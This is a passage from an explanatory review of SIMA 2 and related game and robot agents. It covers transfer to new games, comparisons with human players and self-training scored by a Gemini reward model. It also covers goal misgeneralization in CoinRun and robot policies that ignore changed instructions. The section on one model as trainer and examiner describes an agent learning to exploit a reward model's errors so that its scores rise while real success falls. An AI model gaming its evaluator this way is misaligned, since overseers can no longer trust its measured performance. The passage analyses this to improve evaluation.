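Gemini's general knowledge, such as what berries and shelters look like and that people use axes to cut wood, still helps in a new game. ASKA is also a fairly easy test of transfer because it resembles Valheim, and skills learned in one Viking survival game, such as gathering sticks and building, help in another. But SIMA 1 had also trained on Valheim and managed very little in ASKA, so practice in a similar game was not enough by itself.

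Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself either, since the untuned Gemini models failed more than 90% of the tasks they tried in SIMA 2's training environments. The team does not report testing them in ASKA or Minecraft, where the results would have shown more directly what knowledge alone can achieve.

Knowledge and skill probably multiply each other's effects. Suppose an agent works out what to do in 80% of tasks and has the skill to do it in half of those. Its success rate would be 40%. If it understood only 10% of tasks, the rate would fall to 5%, and if it had the skill for only 5% of the tasks it understood, the rate would fall to 4%. There is therefore no single way to divide the 40% between knowledge and skill. A more useful experiment would remove one source at a time, for example by training a version of SIMA 2 without Valheim and testing it in ASKA.

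### Comparing SIMA 2 with first-time players

To judge how hard these tasks are, the team recruited people with general video game experience but none with ASKA or Minecraft. The players received written instructions on the controls and basic rules, but no advice on the tasks. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks.

The team used only first attempts because people learn a game's basic rules and the layout of its world within two or three tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's ability to cope with a new game is "approaching that of a human encountering these complex environments for the first time".

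It also warns against reading too much into direct comparisons, because people and agents often failed in different ways. People were more likely to run out of time, while agents explored badly. Someone still walking towards the campfire when time runs out has understood the task and may need only another minute, but an agent that keeps searching the same clearing may gain nothing from extra time. A longer time limit could therefore widen the gap between their scores without either understanding the game any better.

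The samples are also small. A score of 32% corresponds to 8 of 25 tasks, and 19% to 3 of 16, so one more success in Minecraft would raise the human score by about six points. The team describes the subsets as representative, but the agents were scored on the full sets of tasks.

These players had never played Minecraft, whereas Gemini had very likely learned a lot about it from text and images, so SIMA 2 was not a newcomer in the same sense. The comparison is fairer in ASKA, which neither the players nor the model knew much about.

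### The Gunk and worlds generated by Genie 3

ASKA and Minecraft are both open-world games about gathering and building. For a greater contrast, the team tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a dark, story-driven adventure in which the player cleans up a planet with a handheld suction tool. A person gave the agent step-by-step instructions, and it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game before the team stopped. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of gunk.

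None of SIMA 2's training games has a tool like the one in The Gunk. The screen showed the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD", and the agent worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It did not need specific knowledge of The Gunk to do this. Gemini's ability to read and interpret the prompt helped, as did the common convention of using the left mouse button to act on things.

The person giving the instructions decided what to do next, so the demonstration does not show that SIMA 2 could find its own way through the story. It is also a weak test of instruction following, because a story-driven game usually leads the player from one obstacle to the next, and most players would clear gunk that blocked their way without being asked.

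The team also tested SIMA 2 in realistic natural and urban scenes created with Genie 3, a world model that generates each new image from a description, the earlier images and the player's actions. SIMA 2 could walk to particular places or objects in many of these scenes. The agent had trained only in games and research environments, and it could not have seen these exact scenes before because they did not exist until the team generated them. However, Gemini had learned from many pictures of real streets and forests.

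TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal" and that it responds only to the agent's actions. A generator that had access to the goal might make the task easier, for example by drawing a red door ahead of an agent looking for one. The same article reports that the model retains up to a minute of what it has generated, so a place may look different if the agent comes back later. Some failures in these worlds could therefore be caused by the generator.

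Like the earlier demonstrations, these show what SIMA 2 can do but not how reliably. Nobody outside the team knows how many attempts the agent made or how the team chose which ones to show. Generated worlds would suit a more informative test. The team could have Genie generate a path with a red mushroom on one side and a blue one on the other, then tell the agent to go to each in turn.

Outside researchers have commented on SIMA 2 but have not published their own measurements. According to NYU Tandon, Togelius called it an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded. He remarked that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games" and was open-minded about whether the work would help with robots.

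DeepMind has since replaced Genie 3 with Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) introduced in *Genie 4* in October 2026. The new model adds sound and more realistic physics, and Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. Genie 4 can also receive more information about the goal. In a robotics example in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a Gemini model plans the steps of a task and sends them to Genie 4 as captions while the world is running. A generator given the plan might show it succeeding even when the robot's actions are wrong, so a fair test of an agent would have to keep the goal out of the captions. Google DeepMind mentions training agents like SIMA only as a future use of Genie 4, and Moufarek and Bolton gave no new scores for SIMA 2 in August 2026, so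 the 2025 results are still the ones to use.

### How SIMA 2 learns from its own attempts

SIMA 2 still failed many tasks in the held-out games. Instead of recording more human play, the team set up a loop in which the agent practises and other Gemini models act as its teacher and examiner:

1. A Gemini model called the task setter looks at the current state of the game and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there, such as "Gather the berries".
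2. SIMA 2 tries to carry out the instruction, and the system records a video of the attempt.
3. A second Gemini model, the reward model, scores the video from 0 to 100. Its written guidelines cover several things, including whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The system adds the attempt and its score to a collection of the agent's own experience.
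5. The team trains SIMA 2 on this collection, and the improved agent goes back to the first step.

The team does not specify how the scores affect training. The agent might, for example, copy only its best attempts, or also learn to avoid its worst. In either case, training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The task setter can also use the agent's earlier results to focus on the agent's weaknesses. ASKA's crafting menu is very different from the menus in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. The task setter gave the agent more crafting practice, and it eventually learned to use the menu.

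The reward model replaces the checks that people would otherwise have to write for each task. It can score a video against any instruction, which is useful as long as the scores are accurate.

The penalty for unnecessary actions should encourage the agent to follow instructions, because it discourages the agent from gathering everything in sight before doing what it was told. The human judges' rule about irrelevant actions did much the same for SIMA 1. The choice of tasks may weaken this effect. A task setter that looks for something achievable will often propose the obvious thing, such as picking up the sticks at the agent's feet, and the agent can then earn a high score by doing whatever is obvious in the scene. The team could rewrite the task setter's prompt to also ask for feasible tasks that are less obvious.

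The Decoder describes SIMA 2 as designed to improve without human input and compares the approach to Voyager, a Minecraft bot that used the language model GPT-4 to learn from play. None of the gameplay that SIMA 2 learned from in this loop came from people, but people wrote the prompts for the task setter and the reward model, and judged the recordings that the team used to adjust the scoring.

### Practice in ASKA

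The team first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of ASKA tasks so that it could track progress over time. The tasks included gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the menu of the workshop hut. At first, SIMA 2 reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed them all, and its average score rose above that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

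If a task's score is an average over several attempts, an agent can pass every task without succeeding on every attempt. For example, an agent that scores 100 half the time and 10 the other half gets 55 and passes. The team also tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so the result shows that it can learn those tasks but not whether it can do new ones.

The comparison with experienced players is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring penalises unnecessary actions. People lose marks when they look around, take detours or adjust their aim, whereas the agent was trained specifically to score well. Expert No Man's Sky players lost marks for similar reasons.

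In a second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks, focusing on skills that help a player advance in the game. A person then guided the agent through a new game of ASKA with instructions. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

### One model as trainer and examiner

In the fixed-task experiment, the reward model's scores determined which behaviour training reinforced and also measured how much the agent improved. If those scores were based on a wrong interpretation of an instruction, training would teach the agent the same interpretation, and the scores would still go up.

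If the reward model misidentifies a large water barrel as a rain collector, it gives the agent a high score for walking to the barrel when told to go to the rain collector. The agent then learns to go to the barrel more reliably, and its measured success rises towards 100% although it never reaches the right object. The agent may make the same mistake from the start, because it is also built on Gemini.

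Training can also increase the effect of the reward model's mistakes, because the agent gains by finding whatever the model wrongly accepts. In this invented example, the reward model recognises 90% of real successes but also passes some failures:

| | Real successes in 100 attempts | Share of failures that the model passes | Successes that the model counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 30 | 20% | 41 |
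| After practice, if the agent learned the tasks | 83 | 20% | 78 |
| After practice, if it also learned to exploit the model's mistakes | 40 | 70% | 78 |

The reward model counts 78 successes in each of the last two cases, but the agent succeeded 83 times in one and 40 times in the other, so only an independent check can distinguish them.

The team took a small set of recordings in which people had compared two attempts and chosen the better one, then adjusted the reward model's prompt so that the model's scores matched these preferences. This makes the model less likely to reward something people would find absurd, but the team does not report how often the model and the human judges agreed.

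Preferences between pairs of attempts also don't show what score should count as success. Suppose one reward model scores three attempts at the same task at 70, 55 and 40, and another scores them at 45, 30 and 15. Both rankings match a person's preferences equally well because they put the attempts in the same order. But with a pass mark of 50, the first model counts two successes and the second counts none. The team's finding that SIMA 2 went from passing under a quarter of the tasks to passing all of them depends on this pass mark. The team had also collected yes-or-no judgments of success from people, which would be better suited to setting the pass mark, but it describes using only the pairs to adjust the scores.

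The reward model may also become less reliable as the agent practices, because the team adjusted it using a fixed set of recordings and practice changes how the agent behaves. If the agent finds an odd way of earning points that never appeared in those recordings, the model's earlier agreement with people is little evidence that it will judge that behavior as they would.

The shelter is the best evidence that SIMA 2 really improved, because ASKA's own rules determine whether the player has built one, regardless of the reward model's score. The agent also had to carry out a series of different instructions to build it, although these probably followed the usual order of play. But a single milestone cannot confirm the scores on the fixed tasks. The team already had programs for checking ASKA tasks, which it had used to compare SIMA 1 and SIMA 2. Running them again after practice, or asking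 people to judge the new recordings, would have shown how much of the measured improvement was real.

### From city streets to forests

The team repeated the experiment in Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural scenes, where its tasks included finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all of the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in the natural scenes, although it had not practised there.

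The agent's improvement in the forests is stronger evidence of learning than its results on the fixed tasks in ASKA, because it cannot have come from memorising the streets. The agent must have learned something more general, such as how to search a scene or when to stop.

However, testing in new worlds does not solve the problem of the shared reward model. The same model scored attempts in both settings, so behaviour that exploited its flaws in one would also raise scores in the other. For example, if the model tended to give high scores whenever a brightly coloured object filled the middle of the screen, an agent that had learned to walk up to bright objects in a candy store would also score better in a forest with a red mushroom.

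The result is weak evidence of instruction following, as the same example shows. A red mushroom stands out among green plants, so an agent that heads for the most striking thing in view may reach it whatever it was told. The team does not report how the agent behaved when several objects were equally noticeable and only the instruction identified the right one.

### What SIMA 2 still had to learn

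In zero-shot tests on ASKA, before any practice, SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of the fixed tasks, even though the game resembles one it trained on and many of the tasks sound simple. It often lacked knowledge specific to the game, such as how the crafting menu works or how to put out a campfire. SIMA 1's zero-shot agents had the same weakness, which Gemini's knowledge appears to have reduced but not eliminated.

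Some of the gaps concerned the meaning of words. SIMA 2 had to learn what ASKA's rain collector looks like, for example, which is a matter of instruction grounding rather than keyboard skill. An agent that approaches several objects and gets a high score at one of them can learn to connect that object with the words. This works only if the reward model recognises the object, and the agent also learns the reward model's mistakes.

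Newcomers in the human tests learned the basics of a game after two or three tasks, while SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of attempts and training. ASKA was no longer a held-out game once SIMA 2 had practised in it, and the team does not report whether this practice made the agent better or worse at other games. Moufarek and Bolton list learning new skills without forgetting old ones among the problems DeepMind hopes to study in EVE Online.

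## Robots and a simpler game agent that act sensibly but ignore the goal

The SIMA reports mostly give average success rates and describe few failures in detail, so they rarely show what an agent did instead of following its instruction. Robotics researchers have studied this directly in vision-language-action models, which are the same general type of policy as SIMA 2. Many of these models complete their usual tasks almost perfectly but keep doing them when someone asks for something else.

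Researchers had already seen a similar failure in a much simpler game agent. The cause is easier to see in that agent because it received no instructions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the far right. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, and it learned to do so reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

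This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, as STEVE-1 did when it punched the wrong animal. It differs from a capability failure, such as getting stuck or dying. The reward was also correct, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But in training, running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so nothing pushed the agent towards pursuing the coin itself.

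Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new places, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one during training but not afterwards. The CoinRun training levels had many different layouts, which taught the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

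It can be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned instead of the intended one. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall behind the coin, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Yet the part of its network that estimates future reward gave the highest values just before the wall, so that part had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

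Success rates can also mislead, because an agent may reach the goal by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent, used to estimate how often a player would pick up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%. SIMA 1's no-language agent has the same purpose as this baseline.

### Moving the coin in some training levels

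Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in it.

In other games, agents needed more varied training levels to learn the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese placed within a region at the upper right of a maze. As they enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of informative levels in three simple maze games. With ordinary training,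 about 1% of levels had to be informative in one game and about 10% in the other two.

A small share of training cases can fail to teach an agent the goal, because ignoring those cases barely lowers its average reward. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets at least 0.99 on average, while a perfect mouse gets at most 1. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, which closely resembles the earlier example of the knife and the board.

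Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earned. For the corner-seeking mouse, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere, so the method selects those rare levels more often. In the corner game, it worked when only 1% of the original levels were informative, and some versions worked with fewer. It did badly in a more complex game when its estimates of the best possible reward were poor. It also can't select informative levels that never occur, unless it can create them.

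In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could not notice that the coin had moved.

### Robots that never saw their instructions

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a robot policy receives its goal as an input, but it can still take a vision shortcut, acting on the scene alone. *LangForce* tested this by training a policy with the instructions hidden. The policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated household tasks from RoboCasa, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

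A good score here is almost no evidence of instruction following, as with the single-task scenes in the *LangForce* experiment described earlier. It also does not show that the ordinary policy ignored its instructions.

Another experiment used recordings of real robots in more varied surroundings. The policy trained without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary policy. *LangForce* calls these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary policy succeeded 55.2% of the time. The ordinary policy had evidently learned something useful from its instructions.

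*LangForce* adds a training objective that favours actions from which the instruction could be guessed. SIMA 1's guidance has a similar effect, but only while the agent plays. The new objective raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in the unfamiliar scenes and from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa. The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm, using 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. The ordinary policy moved the requested vegetable in 71 of 120 trials, and the policy with the extra objective did so in 97. Because the instructions were balanced, these results show that varying them within a scene had not fully solved the problem, although some of the failures may have been poor grips rather than wrong choices.

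### The same scene with a different instruction

Hiding the instruction tests whether a policy can do without it, while changing the instruction tests whether the policy follows it. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built a test called LIBERO-CF from the scenes of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They kept each layout but wrote counterfactual instructions that asked for something feasible but unusual there. Some asked for an object that had only been part of the background, and others for a different sequence of steps. One group of tasks added objects absent from the policy's LIBERO training.

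The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it completed the scene's usual task instead. The table gives averages for three leading policies.

| Policy | Usual task, with its instruction | Usual task, with no instruction | Touched the newly requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the usual task instead |
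|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When the researchers asked π0 for something new, it completed the usual task almost five times as often as the requested one. Yet it also did badly without an instruction, so poor performance without one doesn't show that a model follows instructions closely.

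Fang and colleagues tested whether some of the new tasks were too hard for the robots. For one group of tasks, they removed the object that the robot usually handled in each scene and kept the instructions the same. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do.

The researchers also adapted SIMA 1's guidance method, applying it to the robot's movements instead of to action scores and using a second policy trained without language as the comparison. For π0.5, success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the rate of completing the usual task instead fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the robot still did the wrong task more often than the right one. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Stronger guidance made the movements less accurate.

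STEVE-1's developers hid its goal at random during training, but doing the same with the robots' instructions did not work. π0.5's success rate on one group of new tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance, because the policy relied still more on the scene.

A few extra demonstrations did much more. For each scene in one real-robot experiment, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of a main task and zero, one or two of each of two other tasks. These are the combined results for four of the less common tasks:

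| Demonstrations of each less common task | Their share of the scene's recordings | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 9% | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 17% | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

As with the moved coins, a few examples that separate the intended goal from the habit can have a large effect. The results behind the totals vary a lot, though. For one of the four tasks, two demonstrations worked slightly worse than one.

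Habits from training also affected when the robot stopped. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked to move only the apple, it often added the banana. A test that checked only whether the apple had reached the tray would have missed this.

### Newer robots with the same problem

Later policies have the same problem. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested π0.5 and three newer policies by asking them for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. On real robots, the two policies tested picked up the original object in 74% and 91% of trials.

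The instruction still had some effect on these policies. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence lowered their success, and a simple classifier could usually identify the requested object from the policy's internal activity. But this information rarely determined which object the robot picked up. This fault differs from the one Trinh and colleagues found in CoinRun, where the agent seemed not to represent the coin.

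In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used an even stricter test, starting robots from the same state several times and asking for a different object each time. Ten policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states. Choosing without regard to the instruction would have worked in 16%. The policies did worse because they tended to prefer the same object each time, and a fixed preference can't satisfy all the instructions.

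An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 controlled the robot through software tools and followed every instruction in 88% of the states, so the requests were clear and feasible. Li and colleagues also found that missing manipulation skills did not explain the policies' failures. Instruction following partly recovered when an agent chose the object and the policy controlled only the movement.

Robots often act even when they are given no instruction. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction. All six started moving in every trial, and five often completed a task that nobody had requested. For two of the policies, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out, but not whether it started moving. After further training to hold still, one policy stopped completing unrequested tasks but did not reliably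 stay motionless.

### When a word triggers a memorised movement

The policies described so far relied too much on the scene and too little on the instruction, but a policy can also respond strongly to a word and still get its meaning wrong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task in which a robot must choose between an upper and a lower object, one red and one blue. In training, the word "red" was paired with a downward movement. The researchers then recombined the colours and positions so that the red object was on top. The robots could already reach both positions.

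The table shows how often each policy chose the right object. Guessing would give 50%.

| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red", now at the top | "Blue", now at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T N1.6 did far worse than chance with colours because its movements depended strongly on the word. "Red" made it reach down, wherever the red object was. The policy had language conditionality without grounding, as defined earlier. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction was, so its 95% for "red" is probably luck. π0.5 often stopped partway, and the researchers suspect that the word and the image were prompting opposite movements.

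Guidance might make GR00T N1.6's mistake worse by amplifying the downward movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that an instruction can affect a robot in two ways. It can help the robot find the named object in the image, or it can directly trigger a familiar movement. Ordinary guidance strengthens both effects. The paper proposes separating them so that guidance can strengthen the first and suppress the second.

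Sequences of tasks can become habits too. In another experiment from the April 2026 study, robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they usually reached for the burger first, and the three policies succeeded in 0% to 15% of trials. Training had always started with two burgers on the table. When the researchers started with one, the robots skipped it and went straight to the fries, as if they had already packed a burger.

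### New instructions and actions for old recordings

CAST, the method by Glossop and colleagues, adds alternative instructions and movements to existing recordings. A program first divides each recording into simple movements, such as turning left or going forward. Where one movement ends and another begins, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests something else the robot could have done and the basic command for it. For example, if the robot turned right into a hallway, Gemini might suggest turning left towards a door. The simpler policy then turns that command into movements, which become an alternative ending to the recording.

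The method produced 86,000 of these alternative movements from 16,000 navigation recordings. Human judges found only about 70% of the new instructions fully accurate. The most common error was in how the movement related to the surroundings. Some of the new endings would probably have caused a collision.

The imperfect data still produced the doubling in success mentioned earlier. In tests of 27 instructions in hallways, a kitchen and a park, the robot's success rate was 27 percentage points higher than with an otherwise identical policy. But in a smaller test in the hallways, success fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of the robot.

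An experiment with a robot arm suggests that the method works mainly by helping the robot choose what to do. When there was only one plausible object to handle, the policies trained with and without the new data did about equally well. When there were other plausible objects nearby, the policy trained with the new data succeeded twice as often. If the data had mainly improved the robot's movements, that policy should have done better in both cases.

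Adding more scenes would not necessarily have had this effect, and adding more wordings would not have had it either. Suppose a recording shows a robot driving straight ahead, and researchers label it "go forward", "continue down the path" and seven other ways. The instruction is now harder to guess from the image, but every version calls for the same movement, so a policy can still predict the movement equally well without the instruction. If they instead add three instructions that call for turning left, turning right and stopping, and all four are equally common, the instruction provides 2 bits of information about what to do.

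*ManipScope* describes a real case of the first kind. In the training tasks for its object-choice tests, the instructions varied in wording, but each task had only one goal, so the policies never had to use the words to choose between objects.

### What carries over to SIMA

None of these failure rates is an estimate for SIMA. Many of the robot policies finished training on small datasets that paired each scene with one task. The SIMA agents learned from many hours of open-ended play in which people often chose to do different things in similar places, and setters gave some of the instructions live. The robot tests also mostly involve picking up one of a few objects, while SIMA's tasks range from climbing hills to using menus.

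Comparing scores with and without instructions suggests that SIMA 1 relied on its instructions much more than some of the robots did. In RoboCasa, the policy without instructions achieved 93% of the ordinary policy's score, while SIMA 1's no-language agent achieved less than a fifth of SIMA 1's score. The difference reflects the tests as well as the agents, since the SIMA team tried to choose situations in which acting from habit would fail.

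But a large average effect does not rule out the robots' problem. On the LIBERO tasks where several goals share a scene, π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time with instructions and only 10% without them, so it was clearly using language, but it still fell back on the usual task in most of the counterfactual tests. The SIMA agents might likewise follow instructions where players did many different things and ignore them where players nearly always did the same thing.

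Building SIMA 2 on Gemini does not guarantee that it follows instructions, because the robot policies also began as pretrained models that understood their instructions. SIMA 2 may have kept more of that understanding because its training mixed in ordinary pretraining data, whereas the standard robot policy in *LangForce* lost the ability to write coherent text. But Jiang and colleagues' results show that a policy can represent the requested object internally and still pick up another one.

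Reinforcement learning does not fully solve the problem either, since the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. SIMA 2 had an advantage because people suggested several tasks from the same starting point, which works like moving the coin in CoinRun. When it practised alone, the task setter could also choose tasks that targeted its weaknesses, much as regret-based training does. Such practice would correct a bad habit only if some of the tasks conflicted with that habit.

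CAST points to a gap in SIMA 2's training data as described. The team used Gemini to write additional labels for recorded play, but these labels describe what the player already did. They can teach the agent new words for an action without teaching it to choose a different action when the instruction changes. Examples of different actions from the same starting point would be fairly easy to collect in a game. The team could reload a saved position beside a tree and record one player chopping it down, another climbing a hill and a third walking back to the ship.

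## Other agents that play many games or finish Minecraft

Other groups have trained game agents on data quite different from SIMA's. For each agent, it matters what it could do in games it had not trained on and whether anyone tested that a different instruction changes its behaviour. Results on unfamiliar games are now common, but instruction tests are still rare, even though robotics researchers have shown how to do them.

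### NitroGen: transfer without language

NVIDIA's NitroGen cannot receive instructions. According to the *NitroGen* paper, the researchers adapted its network from GR00T N1, a robot policy, and removed the part that reads language. The model takes a single image and produces the next 16 gamepad actions. NVIDIA and several universities trained it on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show a picture of the player's controller in a corner of the screen, and used a program to read the button presses from that picture.

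In the notation used earlier, NitroGen is by design a scene-only policy, π(action | screen). The researchers saw no benefit from giving it extra past images, probably because the current image in an action game already shows what to do. They also chose their 30 test tasks, spread over ten games, so that the opening scene makes the right behaviour clear. That is a sensible way to test a model without language, but a player could not tell NitroGen to take the left of two doors.

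The transfer experiment mentioned earlier, in which NitroGen learned a game left out of its initial training, covered two games. Compared with training from scratch, the initial training raised task completion by a relative average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D role-playing game. With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the relative gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game.

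SIMA 1's zero-shot agents showed the same split between general and game-specific skills as NitroGen. NitroGen showed it without using any language, so the split alone is not evidence that an agent has learned what words mean.

### Lumine: one game, then three more

ByteDance's Seed research group trained its agent Lumine on a single game, Genshin Impact, in which the player explores a large fantasy world, fights monsters and solves puzzles. *Lumine* (2025) describes three stages of training, starting from an open 7-billion-parameter model of images and text. The model learned first from 1,731 hours of play, nearly all without instructions, then from 200 hours of play with instructions, and finally from 15 hours of play for which people had written down the reasoning behind the player's actions.

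After the first stage, the model readily picked up nearby objects and attacked nearby enemies, but it had trouble stopping what it was doing to go somewhere else. The researchers therefore looked for moments when players switched activities, cut a four-second clip around each switch, and had GPT-4.1 write instructions for it. These are still hindsight labels, but they come from the moments when an instruction is most useful, because the player's recent movements fit the old activity.

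The final version of Lumine then played three other games without further training or changes to its prompt. In Wuthering Waves, another open-world role-playing game, it finished the first two missions in 107 minutes, while new players averaged 101. In Honkai: Star Rail, which has turn-based combat, it finished the first chapter and reached the next planet in 7 hours, compared with 4.7 hours for new players. It could not complete longer tasks in Black Myth: Wukong, a harder game with realistic graphics.

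Lumine carried over habits from Genshin Impact along with skills. It tried to jump across gaps in Honkai: Star Rail, where characters cannot jump. In Wuthering Waves, it called monsters by names from Genshin Impact and sometimes misread the prompt to press F as E, the key for a combat skill.

An agent can therefore play new games for long stretches without training on many games, at least when the new games share controls and conventions with the one it trained on. Genshin Impact is also unusually varied for a single game. The researchers did not run the original model, without game training, in the three new games, so it is unclear how much of Lumine's performance came from training on Genshin Impact and how much from its earlier training on images and text.

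### Does Lumine do what it is told?

Lumine's benchmark contains 141 tasks in Genshin Impact. On the simple ones, the version trained on instructions succeeded more than 80% of the time in every category, a 61% relative improvement over the first-stage version. The first-stage version must therefore have completed about half of the simple tasks or more, although it had seen little instruction data. The gap between SIMA 1 and its no-language agent was much larger. The tests probably explain much of this difference, because Lumine's simple tasks usually involve a target in plain view, which an agent may approach out of habit.

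Habits picked up in the first stage also made the agent worse at some tasks. A version that skipped that stage was slightly better at talking to characters, apparently because players in the unlabelled recordings often walk past characters without stopping.

The closest *Lumine* comes to varying the instruction in a fixed scene is a set of four examples. The researchers gave the agent a short instruction, then a more detailed one for the same goal:

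| Short instruction | Success | What the detailed instruction added | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect an object floating in the air | 20% | Climb the stone pillar on the right first | 100% |
| Collect an object floating on water | 0% | Switch character and freeze the water | 20% |
| Collect iron ore | 40% | Hit the ore, then pick up what drops | 100% |
| Collect a chest behind a wall of wind | 40% | Start an air current to get inside | 80% |

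The average rose from 25% to 75% with the scene unchanged, so the words affected what Lumine did. But the goal stayed the same in each pair. The examples therefore show that Lumine can use advice about how to reach an object, not whether it would ignore that object if told to fetch something else. The researchers saw some failures to follow instructions. When told to pick up the flower on the left, the agent sometimes turned away and looked for another one. It also sometimes wandered off after defeating two of three requested monsters.

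The hours-long missions are weaker evidence of instruction following, because a golden marker on the screen pointed to the next objective. Lumine started each mission with the instruction to complete the main story, which its own written thoughts then replaced. Following the marker nearly always meant following the instruction too, much as running right also meant fetching the coin in CoinRun.

Lumine lost the quest marker when it accidentally turned off quest tracking in a region it had never trained on. It wrongly believed that it had turned tracking back on, and wandered for about two hours until it reopened the quest menu. In other places, where the marker pointed straight through an obstacle, Lumine would start on the necessary detour, then turn back towards the marker. *Lumine* attributes this to the agent's four-second memory of recent images, and a person might also get lost without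 a marker. Still, Lumine seems to have relied heavily on the marker to stay on its goal.

### Game-TARS and the habit of pressing W

ByteDance Seed's other agent, Game-TARS, learned from over 20,000 hours of play and more than 500 games. It also learned from general image and text data, and from recordings of agents doing office and programming work. Like SIMA, it uses a keyboard and mouse. The model may ignore its instructions and press whichever keys were most common in training, such as W to walk forward, a problem that *Game-TARS* (2025) calls "behavioral inertia."

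Part of the cause is that players hold keys down. More than 90% of the recorded actions simply repeat the previous one, so a model can predict most of them by copying. The researchers reduced the weight of repeated actions in training. The first action in a run counts fully, the second counts half, the third a quarter, and so on:

weight of the *k*th identical action = (1/2)^(k − 1)

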